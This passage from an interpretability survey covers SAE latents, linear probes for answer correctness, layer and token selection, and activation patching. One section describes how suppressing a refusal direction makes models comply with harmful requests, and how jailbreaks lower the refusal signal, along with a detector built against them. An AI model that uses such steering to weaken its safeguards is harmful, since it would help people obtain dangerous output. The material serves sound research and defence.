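z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b))), ĥ = W_decᵀz + b

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the hidden state h into thousands of numbers called latents. ReLU sets negative latents to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The decoder then builds ĥ, a reconstruction of h, from one direction per active latent. Training makes ĥ close to h and uses no labels for the attribute.

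A researcher then looks for a latent that is more active in one group than in the other. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, scored latent j on pairs of prompts by

(mean of zⱼ with the attribute − mean of zⱼ without it) / standard deviation of the paired differences

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents for known and unknown names with a similar contrast. The approach relies on the dictionary having a single latent for the attribute, but it may have none, or several that each cover part of it. With 16,384 latents to choose from, some will separate the two sides of a small contrast set by chance, so the chosen latent has to be tested on new questions.

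A latent has two directions, which can differ. Its encoder row determines when it becomes active, and the autoencoder adds its decoder row to the hidden state. Yap trained ridge probes on all the latents at once and passed their weights through the decoder to get steering vectors. Probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks explained almost the same share of the variation in their labels, 0.792 and 0.795. The tool-use vector made the model call more tools, while the risk vector only suppressed what the model was already doing. This is a loose test of the probes, since a vector built from the decoder isn't the direction along which a probe's score rises fastest.

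Probes on latents are not clearly better than probes on hidden states. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) predicted when Gemma 3 4B would answer wrongly, using the hidden state just before each answer. On medical datasets left out of training, logistic probes on 16,384 latents reached an AUROC of 0.635, compared with 0.627 for probes on the hidden states. On reading comprehension, the probes on latents did worse, scoring 0.721 compared with 0.763.

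### Predicting a correct answer from the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the difference in means to test whether a model's hidden state, before it starts to answer, predicts whether the answer will be right. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For training they used about 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia on many topics. After three sample questions with answers, each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers set aside 10,000 questions for picking a layer, divided the rest into five parts and computed the direction from four parts at a time. They scored new questions with the centred formula above, treating questions the model got right as the group that has the attribute.

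They compared the direction with two kinds of baseline that don't use hidden states. For the first, they trained classifiers on OpenAI text embeddings of the questions, using either logistic regression or XGBoost, which combines decision trees and can fit non-linear patterns. For the second, they asked the model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer correctly.

The direction was then tested on five other datasets: birth years of notable people, the countries where cities are located, simple arithmetic, Olympic gold medals, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. The first number in each table cell is the AUROC of the direction trained on TriviaQA, and the second is that of the best baseline.

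| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
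| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

The direction beat every baseline in all six models on people (by 0.06 to 0.12) and cities (by 0.07 to 0.22). On medals, its lead was at most 0.11, and text embeddings did better than the direction for Qwen. On arithmetic, the direction beat every baseline by a wide margin in five models, but for Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence did better.

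Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that is not in the text of the question. The results on new datasets partly support this, since the embedding classifiers transferred much less well than the direction. But on TriviaQA itself, XGBoost on text embeddings beat the direction for every model, so the text is quite predictive, and a stronger text-based predictor might transfer too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a fine-tuned language model to predict from the visible text, and found that probes on hidden states did not beat it across questions. The direction's scores may also reflect fame. Among Mistral's correct answers to the birth-year questions, the highest-scoring ones were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A baseline that counts how often each name appears on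 the web would show how much of the score fame explains.

A cut-off may also fail to transfer even when the AUROC is high. For Ministral, the TriviaQA direction ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but with the cut-off chosen on TriviaQA, it classified only 50% of them correctly. A direction and cut-off fitted to city questions classified 77% correctly.

Neither the direction nor any baseline predicted success on GSM8K well. The researchers suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions. Their arithmetic results count against this explanation, because the same direction reached 0.78 to 0.86 on sums such as 5 plus 2. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the sample answers in the prompt gave only the final number, which encouraged the models to answer without writing out the steps. The models solved only 11 to 44% of the problems. Directions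 fitted to GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA direction, so the hidden states did contain some information about success on GSM8K, but along a different direction.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that received this reply had lower scores than those the models attempted and got wrong, so the researchers suggest that the direction also measures confidence. However, they had counted these replies as wrong answers when they computed the direction. Including them pulled the mean of the wrong group towards these questions, which partly explains their low scores. Computing the direction from attempted answers alone would remove this problem, which can be serious. In the data Sadeghi and Becker used for their direction for unanswerable questions, abstentions made up 68 to 92% of the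 group with no correct answer.

### Sample size and linearity

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got usable results with a direction computed from only 160 training questions, and with 2,560 they matched the results from the full set of 48,540. They argue that this strongly supports the linear representation hypothesis, because a difference in means would probably need far more data if the signal were highly non-linear.

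The inference is weak because an average converges as the sample grows, whatever the shape of the groups. How quickly the direction converges depends on how far apart the two means are relative to the spread, and on how many dimensions the spread occupies. A non-linear signal doesn't slow convergence. In the example of four clusters with equal means, the AUROC would stay near 0.5 with 160 examples or with a million. If the signal is partly linear, the probe will quickly reach the score that the linear part allows and miss the rest. The results therefore show that the group means differ in a way that is easy to estimate, but not how much other information the hidden states contain.

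A non-linear classifier trained on the same hidden states would test whether a linear boundary suffices. The study's only non-linear classifier, XGBoost, used text embeddings instead. Lee, Seo and Lim made this comparison for hallucinated answers, and a small neural network came within 0.002 AUROC of the logistic probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that a linear boundary suffices when the answer is already in the text, but it does not settle whether one suffices for questions alone.

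### Checks on a direction

Testing a probe on datasets left out of training is the most demanding check, and many correctness probes do poorly on it. Jafar and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset. Average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 when the probes were tested on other medical datasets, and from 0.759 to 0.709 on other reading-comprehension datasets. Between the two kinds of task, it was about 0.5, which is chance level. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe on Llama kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when tested on new datasets. In Qwen and Gemma, probes did worse on average than always guessing that label.

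Training on several pooled datasets helps, but explaining why a result improved requires a separate control. Jafar and colleagues trained on eight medical datasets and tested on the ninth. They raised the AUROC from 0.627 to 0.689 by keeping only the 250 of 2,560 entries that separated right from wrong answers most consistently. Random sets of 250 entries averaged 0.678, so most of the gain came from fitting fewer weights rather than from selecting the best entries.

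Control labels measure how much a probe can learn without the attribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states, because the network could memorise almost any assignment of labels to words.

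This design works because words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's label in training and use it at test time. Questions usually occur only once, so random labels bring the score down to chance, as they did for Lee, Seo and Lim. A control for questions should preserve the shortcut that the researcher thinks the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes were only picking up how far into a chain of reasoning each hidden state came from. It shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that a control probe could learn only the success rate at each position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. With questions, a researcher could shuffle labels within each topic or source.

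High selectivity alone doesn't show that the hidden states encode the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that they do. If every unanswerable question in a contrast set is long, a probe for length will have high selectivity, because it will score well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

Finally, the direction should be stable across samples. One test is to compute it separately from each half of the contrast set and take the cosine similarity of the results. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, but it still means the directions are 60 degrees apart. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare directions across token positions, labels and methods in a small model trained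 on an arithmetic game. Even in the attention heads, where agreement was best, the directions for "a solution is still reachable" and "the final answer will be right" had a cosine of only about 0.5.

A probe's score can be stable even when its individual weights change between training splits. Only 4 of the 20 most useful entries in Lee, Seo and Lim's probes were the same across splits, so a list of important entries would be misleading. Repeated splits also show how much a score varies by chance. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 50 random splits to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests, after subtracting the linear effect of prompt length from every entry of the hidden state. The AUROC was 0.881, with a variation of 0.008, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Random splits of one contrast set share the same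 wording, and wording affected Noël's directions far more than the choice of tasks did, so the samples should differ in wording as well as in questions.

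## Choosing the layer and the token position

A model with 80 layers and five post-instruction tokens has 400 hidden states at those tokens for each question, and each combination of layer and token position gives its own direction. Researchers usually run a sweep, in which they fit a direction or probe at every combination, score each one on labelled questions, and arrange the scores in a grid with one row per layer and one column per token position. They usually use the direction from the best-scoring cell in later experiments.

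### Picking the best cell

The best cell's score will be too high if it is measured on the same questions used to choose the cell. Suppose the hidden states carry no information about an attribute, and the test set has 50 questions with the attribute and 50 without it. The AUROC of a single cell then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, but the best of 100 independent cells reaches about 0.65 on average. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so real cells are not independent and the inflation is smaller. Repeating the whole sweep with shuffled labels, as Noël did, shows how large the inflation is.

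Researchers can avoid this problem by computing the directions on one set of questions, choosing the layer and token position on a second, and reporting the score on a third. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used 50% of their entities for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing.

Lugoloobi and Russell had 500 questions per dataset for their difficulty probes, so they used five-fold cross-validation. They fitted each probe on four fifths of the questions, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. They then reported the combination of layer and token position with the highest average score. They chose this combination using the test scores from all 500 questions. A stricter method would choose the combination separately for each test fifth, using only the other four fifths.

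The bias is probably too small to affect the paper's main comparison. With 500 questions, rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.58 have standard errors of roughly 0.01 and 0.03, and the gap between the correlations for human ratings and for language models' ratings was 0.3. The location of the best cell is less certain. If ten layers score within 0.01 of one another, which one scores highest is largely due to chance.

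Even with held-out data, the layer and token position where a probe scores best may not be where the attribute has the most effect on the model. Henry (2026) points out in *Geometric Evolution Maps* that a probe may score best where the two groups of a contrast set differ most in surface form.

### How directions change with depth

A sweep gives one direction per layer. If these are all versions of the same direction, a probe or steering vector from one layer should also work at others. The quickest check is the cosine similarity between directions from different layers.

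Henry studied 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. For each concept and model, Henry divided the layers into regions around the peaks of a separation score and computed the cosine between the difference in means at the start of a region and the one at its end. The average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, and 91.5% of the 493 cosines were below 0.5. Estimation error alone would have lowered the cosines only to about 0.97.

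Other directions are more stable. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for a model's preferences across layers and found two families, one from layers 2 to 17 and one from layers 29 to 59. Within the later family, the cosine between any two probes was at least 0.5, and between probes from adjacent layers it was at least 0.8.

The same paper also tested transfer, by applying the probe from one layer to the hidden states of another and correlating its predictions with held-out preference scores. From layer 26 onwards, a probe from any layer predicted well at any other. Probes from the early layers did poorly on late hidden states, and the reverse. Here the cosines and the transfer scores agree, but they need not, because the residual stream is additive. If d(l) is the difference between the group means at layer l, then

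d(l+1) = d(l) + e(l)

where e(l) is the difference between the next layer's average outputs for the two groups. Suppose that d(l) is (1, 0) and e(l) is (0, 3). The new difference is (1, 3), and its cosine with the old one is 0.32, close to Henry's average. Yet the first coordinate still separates the groups by 1, and the old probe works as well as before unless the layer also added noise to that coordinate. If e(l) is (−1, 3) instead, the layer has overwritten the old signal. The new difference is (0, 3), and the old probe is useless although the attribute is easier to read than ever. A low cosine is compatible with both cases, and only the transfer test tells them apart.

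A concept's direction can also change between layers because the whole space rotates. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer models and fitted a rotation between the hidden states of successive layers on ordinary text, without information about concepts. Through most of the network, this rotation also mapped the concepts from one layer to the next, with an R² of 0.93. The concepts therefore kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another while their individual directions changed. A researcher could fit such a rotation on unrelated text and apply it to the earlier layer's direction before taking its cosine with the later layer's.

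Oskin found that the last few layers changed the hidden states mostly by addition. The best rotation accounted for only 38% of the change, and the hidden states grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation cannot cause. The model's final prediction became the top-scoring token at layer 9.2 on average and remained so in later layers. These figures describe the predicted next token in models with about 125 million parameters, so they may not hold for attributes of questions in large models.

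A direction may turn for several layers and then settle. In Henry's data, directions taken after settling did better because they came from deeper layers, not because they had settled. Directions evaluated just after the end of a region beat directions from the separation peak in 341 of 493 cases. Against directions from control layers at a matched depth, they won only 263 of 493 times, which is indistinguishable from chance. Without that control, the advantage would have been attributed to settling.

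### Growing norms and the separation ratio

Hidden states tend to get longer with depth as each layer adds its output. The distance between two group means can grow for this reason alone, so it is a poor guide to the best layer. Doubling the length of every hidden state does not change cosine similarity or AUROC, but it does change the cut-off a probe needs. If hidden states double in length between layers 10 and 20, a probe with a cut-off of 2 at layer 10 needs a cut-off of 4 at layer 20. If the cut-off stays at 2, the probe's accuracy may fall to chance even though it still ranks the questions perfectly.

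Dividing the distance between the means by the spread within the groups cancels uniform growth. Henry defines the separation at layer l as

S(l) = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀))

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means at that layer, Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices within the groups, and tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. Researchers call ratios of this kind Fisher ratios.

Because S(l) includes the spread in every direction, it can fall while the attribute stays just as readable. In the earlier example, with means (1, 0) and (4, 4) and variances of 1 and 4, the distance is 5, the variances add up to 5, and S is 2.24. If a layer adds 100 coordinates of variance 1 that are unrelated to answerability, S falls to 0.49, but the AUROC along the true difference in means remains 0.98. Measuring the spread only along that direction avoids this problem, since the ratio is then 5 /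 1.71, or 2.9, with or without the extra coordinates.

### Where attributes peak

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, measured separation and steering at each layer of Qwen3-4B for harmful requests, missing knowledge and ambiguity. The table lists their results alongside layer depths from other studies. The number in brackets is the layer number divided by the model's number of layers.

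| Attribute | Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer will be right | Six models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Readable from near the midpoint | – | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Known or unknown entity | Gemma 2 2B | About 9 of 26 (0.35) | – | Ferrando and colleagues |
| Test or real use | 35 models | Median depth 0.46 | – | *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* |
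| Harm | Qwen3-4B | 21 of 36 (0.58) | 17 of 36 (0.47) | Itai and colleagues |
| Missing knowledge | Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 (0.64) | 19 of 36 (0.53) | Itai and colleagues |
| Ambiguity | Qwen3-4B | No clear peak | 20 of 36 (0.56) | Itai and colleagues |
| Difficulty of competition mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 38 of 80 (0.48) | – | Lugoloobi and Russell |
| Difficulty of competition mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61 of 80 (0.76) | – | Lugoloobi and Russell |
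| Difficulty of competition mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 74 of 80 (0.93) | – | Lugoloobi and Russell |
| Difficulty of programming problems | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 42 of 80 (0.53) | – | Lugoloobi and Russell |
| Difficulty of school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 35 of 80 (0.44) | – | Lugoloobi and Russell |

All but two of the peaks lie between a third and two thirds of the way through the model, and both exceptions are Qwen models on difficulty. The Llama-based models in the same study peaked near the middle on all three kinds of problem, with nearly the same scores on competition mathematics. The best layer for difficulty seems to depend on the model family, so a researcher who copied layer 38 from a Llama model to a Qwen model of similar size might end up 20 or 30 layers from the best probe.

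The rows are not strictly comparable because the metrics and token positions differ. Ferrando and colleagues counted how often a latent was active, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used AUROC, Itai and colleagues used a Fisher ratio, and Lugoloobi and Russell used rank correlation. The signal for known entities may peak so early partly because Ferrando and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the name, where the model needs only to have processed the name. The model can represent an attribute of the whole question only after attention has gathered information from all of it.

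A median also hides variation between models. For distinguishing tests from real use, the highest AUROC among the 35 models came from layer 6 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Nguyen and colleagues got their best result with the yes-or-no questions at layer 23 of 80 in a much larger Llama model.

### Why steering may work best at an earlier layer

In Qwen3-4B, steering worked best four layers before the layer where separation peaked, for both harm and missing knowledge. Such a gap is unsurprising, because a vector added at one layer can affect the answer only through later layers. Suppose attention heads in layers 18 to 20 copy a signal for a missing fact from the end of a name to the end of the prompt. Changing the signal at the name in layer 23 would be too late to affect those heads, although a probe could still read it there. A probe may even do better in later layers, because the activations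 there also reflect the model's coming reply, for example through a raised score for "Sorry". Itai and colleagues left out the final layer and note that earlier work on refusal excluded late layers to avoid directions that merely reflect output tokens.

Very early layers may not have computed the attribute yet, and a disturbance there passes through the rest of the network. When Itai and colleagues steered in the early layers, the text often broke down into repetition, and they excluded those layers from their analysis.

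Their sweep changed two other things along with the layer. The first was the relative strength of the intervention. The added vector always had length 16, which is 32% of the length of a hidden state of length 50 but only 8% of one of length 200. If hidden states in Qwen3-4B get longer with depth, as they did in Oskin's models, the intervention was relatively weaker at later layers. That alone could move the apparent optimum towards earlier layers. The second was the vector itself, which they computed separately at each layer. Adding the same vector at several layers, scaled to a constant fraction of the hidden state's length, would separate the effect of the layer from that of the vector.

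The four-layer gap was measured in a single model, and some of it may be due to chance. Itai and colleagues chose the steering layers using the same results they report. With 128 questions per group, an abstention rate also has a standard error of up to about four percentage points. They take the results as evidence that steering works in roughly the layers where the groups are well separated.

Their result for ambiguity fits that conclusion less well. The Fisher ratio showed no notable rise in the middle layers, yet steering there changed how often the model asked for clarification or otherwise abstained. Itai and colleagues suggest that a missing qualifier is harder to separate than a fictional name or a harmful action. The ratio may also have failed to rise because it counts differences in topic as spread within each group. Each ambiguous question was paired with a clear one on nearly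 the same topic, so subtracting within pairs before measuring the spread would remove most of that variation.

Steering at several layers can make up for a poor choice of a single layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that adding a direction at a single layer changed AUROC by at most 0.017 in three models, while adding it at layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama 3.1 8B clearly affected three tasks. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments used different models.

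### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

The choice of token position can determine which attribute a direction represents. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) introduced as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the last token for each layer. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them less likely to refuse harmful ones. Other researchers then often used the projection of a request's activations onto the direction to measure how harmful the request was. But harm and refusal usually occur together, so the direction might represent either.

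Zhao and colleagues found that the exceptions, harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused, grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction but by whether the model accepted or refused them at the end of the template. To measure this at each layer, they computed the centres of the two usual groups, refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones, and checked which centre the exceptions were closer to.

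They then repeated the comparison at every post-instruction token and at the three tokens before them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of exception fell on the correct side for harmfulness in all the models. Since even the adjacent tokens failed this test, there is reason to test each position separately instead of averaging over the end of the prompt.

Distance to a group's centre shows which attribute dominates at a position, but the other attribute may still be present. A probe at the end of the template could test this by separating harmful from harmless instructions among those the model refused, and again among those it accepted. Zhao and colleagues also object that a model might refuse a harmless request because it misjudged the request as harmful, in which case the hidden states at the end of the template could still reflect judged harmfulness.

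To settle this, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the template, each as a difference between group means. Either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so they could not tell the two apart by whether the model refused. They therefore designed a task in which the model should reply affirmatively if it judges a request harmful. After the user's request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table gives the examples they use to illustrate the results.

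| Request | Reply without steering | Reply after steering with the harmfulness direction | Reply after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction. If that direction made requests seem more harmful, the model would have kept answering "Certainly". It switched to "No", a word that often begins a refusal, which suggests that the direction directly promotes refusal language. The cake example is less useful for distinguishing these explanations, because an unchanged "No" could also mean that the vector had no effect.

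For the harmfulness direction, the two experiments support each other, because a change in how the model represents the harmfulness of the request explains both results. If the vector merely promoted affirmative words, it would turn "No" into "Certainly", but it would not make the model refuse harmless instructions. Merely promoting refusals would explain only the refusals.

The reversal depends partly on the fixed wording of the replies. When asked what would happen without this wording, Zhao and colleagues said that a model steered along the refusal direction may ignore the question about harm and decline to answer, or may still say something like "No".

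The distinction can help detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies prompts by the hidden state at the end of the instruction. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts. The harmfulness signal also changed little after further training made a model accept harmful requests. However, harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. *HARC* (2026) builds on the same separation with a training method that couples the two directions to make it harder for attacks to suppress one of them.

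Difficulty shows no comparably sharp division between token positions. In Lugoloobi and Russell's study, half of the best probes for programming problems used the last token, and the rest used one of the four tokens before it. For mathematics, the best positions ranged from the last token to the sixteenth from the end. But the same position can hold different tokens in different models. The second token from the end is the word "assistant" in Qwen's template and a marker in Llama 3's. Lugoloobi and Russell's prompts for competition problems also followed each problem with general advice on solving it, so the last word of the user's message was not the last word of the problem. Researchers should therefore name the token they use, as Zhao and colleagues do, and state what comes between it and the question.

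### Directions over a conversation

The studies above mostly use a single question with nothing before it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a preceding conversation affects a direction for factuality. Factuality is not an attribute of the question alone, but a preceding conversation could affect any direction computed from isolated prompts.

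Researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave Gemma 3 27B each one with both possible answers. They trained a logistic probe to separate true from false answers at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's, then added up the differences to get a margin. A negative margin means false answers score as more factual than true ones on average.

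They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. The margin became negative. This could simply mean that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, where it had to separate true from false answers in either case.

The new probe still failed in some conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Margins stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

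The direction still classified general facts, but statements about the conversation's topic switched sides. The direction may represent what the model would assert in its current role, which usually coincides with what is true. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar explanation. In a scripted argument between two models about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had much less effect than conversations in which it played a part.

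The reversal was present at every layer where factuality could be read reliably, from about layer 24 to 26 of 62 onward, so choosing a different layer would not have avoided it. Checking other layers matters because the researchers had chosen their main layer partly by how well it handled general questions in these same conversations, which would tend to make those questions look stable. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

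For steering, Lampinen and colleagues needed a position before the answer, so they fitted another direction at the token just before it. In an empty context, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it made "No" more likely on questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, the effect was much the same as in an empty context, so a test in that conversation alone would have missed the reversal. The sign of a steering effect can therefore depend on the preceding text. Because the steering direction comes from a different position, the experiment does not show that the reversed factuality scores caused the model's wrong answers.

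## Testing causal effects by activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues used it to trace how facts about a known name reach the end of the prompt. The copied state comes from a real prompt, so the researcher does not have to choose its size, as they would for a steering vector. The resulting combination of states can still be unnatural, because the later layers receive one state from the first prompt and all the others from the second.

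### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents that it has no facts about a person.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the attribute and line up token by token, such as "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" If the names have different numbers of tokens, the same position will hold different words in the two prompts.
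2. Choose two possible first tokens of the reply, here one that begins a date and one that begins an abstention.
3. Run the model on both prompts and store the hidden states from the first.
4. Run the second prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and token position with the stored one. The later layers then compute their outputs from the replacement.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the first prompt. Repeat this for other layers and positions, and average over many pairs.

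The prompt that produces the behaviour of interest is usually called the clean prompt, and the other is called the corrupted prompt, even if nothing is wrong with it.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. If the date token's logit exceeds the abstention token's by 4, the date token is about 55 times as probable. The recovery score expresses the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

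recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching, recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1. When the clean and corrupted runs have nearly equal logit differences, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable, so researchers often discard such pairs.

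Some studies use only the logit of the clean answer, which also rises if the patch raises the logits of all plausible answers by the same amount. The logit difference does not change in that case. The share of patched runs in which the model's answer switches is a stricter measure, but it misses components that contribute only part of an effect.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Inserting a clean state into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the clean answer returns, that state was enough to restore it, given everything the two prompts share. The reverse patch, which inserts a corrupted state into the clean run, tests necessity. If the clean answer disappears, the original state at that location was necessary for it.

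The two tests can disagree. Suppose the Wilson Brown prompt is the clean one, and two attention heads each copy a signal for an unknown name to the end of the prompt. If either signal is enough to make the model abstain, inserting one head's output into the LeBron James run will produce an abstention, so each head is sufficient. But if one head's output is replaced in the Wilson Brown run, the model will still abstain because the other head supplies the signal, so neither head is necessary. If the model abstains only when both signals are present, each head is necessary but neither is sufficient. A researcher who runs only one of the tests could miss both heads.

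### Moving a question to another story

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used patching to study an attribute of every question, what it asks for. They built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks in which a prompt contains some text and a request for one item from it. In one task, a story mentions a city and a character's name and job, and the question asks for one of the three. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

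They took two prompts with different stories and questions, and replaced the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt with the one from the first. Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the second asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob in Paris. The table shows what their results for Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, would mean for these prompts.

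| Layer of the patch | Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | The patch has no effect |
| 15 to 16 | Paris | The first question is applied to the second story |
| After 27 | Valencia | The first prompt's answer is carried over |

The middle row is the important one because Paris is not the answer to either prompt. The patched state must therefore have carried the request for a city rather than a finished answer, and later layers then applied that request to the second story. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching.

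They counted only the 106 model-task pairs in which the model answered correctly more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, patching at the best layer raised the probability of the recombined answer to at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives the correct answer. Choosing the best layer on the same data inflates this figure somewhat, but chance is unlikely to produce recombined answers so consistently. The main exception was an abstract pattern-copying task in large models. Request-patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, which suggests that the state represents the question's meaning rather than its position.

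The effect appeared abruptly at layer 15, but Variengien and Winsor think that earlier layers process the question at its own tokens and that attention then moves the result to the last token. They compared the patched runs of Pythia-2.8B with runs on ordinary prompts that combined the same story and question. In the later layers, the attention patterns and the components' direct effects on the output differed by less than 12%, so the patch seems to have triggered the model's normal process for finding an answer.

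They applied patching to prompts with distracting text that led the model to name the wrong city for a story. Patching in the state from one trusted prompt, which asked for the story's city, raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%. All these prompts asked the same question, so a developer would need a trusted state for every kind of question users ask.

### Why late layers give large effects

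Patching the whole hidden state at the last token usually has its largest effect near the end of the network. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between tools, which are programs they can call, for example to look up the weather. They replaced the last-token state for "What is the weather in Tokyo?" with that for "Hello, how are you today?" and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred first token. In Gemma 3 4B, the average change over five pairs of requests grew from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, the last layer. In 11 of 12 instruction-tuned models, the largest change came at least 89% of the way through the network.

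The model computes its next token only from the last layer's state at the last token, so replacing that state has the same effect on the next token as replacing the entire prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the two effects are exactly equal, and that the same is true of patching every token position at one layer if the prompts have the same length. A recovery of 1 in either case follows from the architecture and would occur wherever the model chose the tool, so it does not show that these models choose a tool in their last layers.

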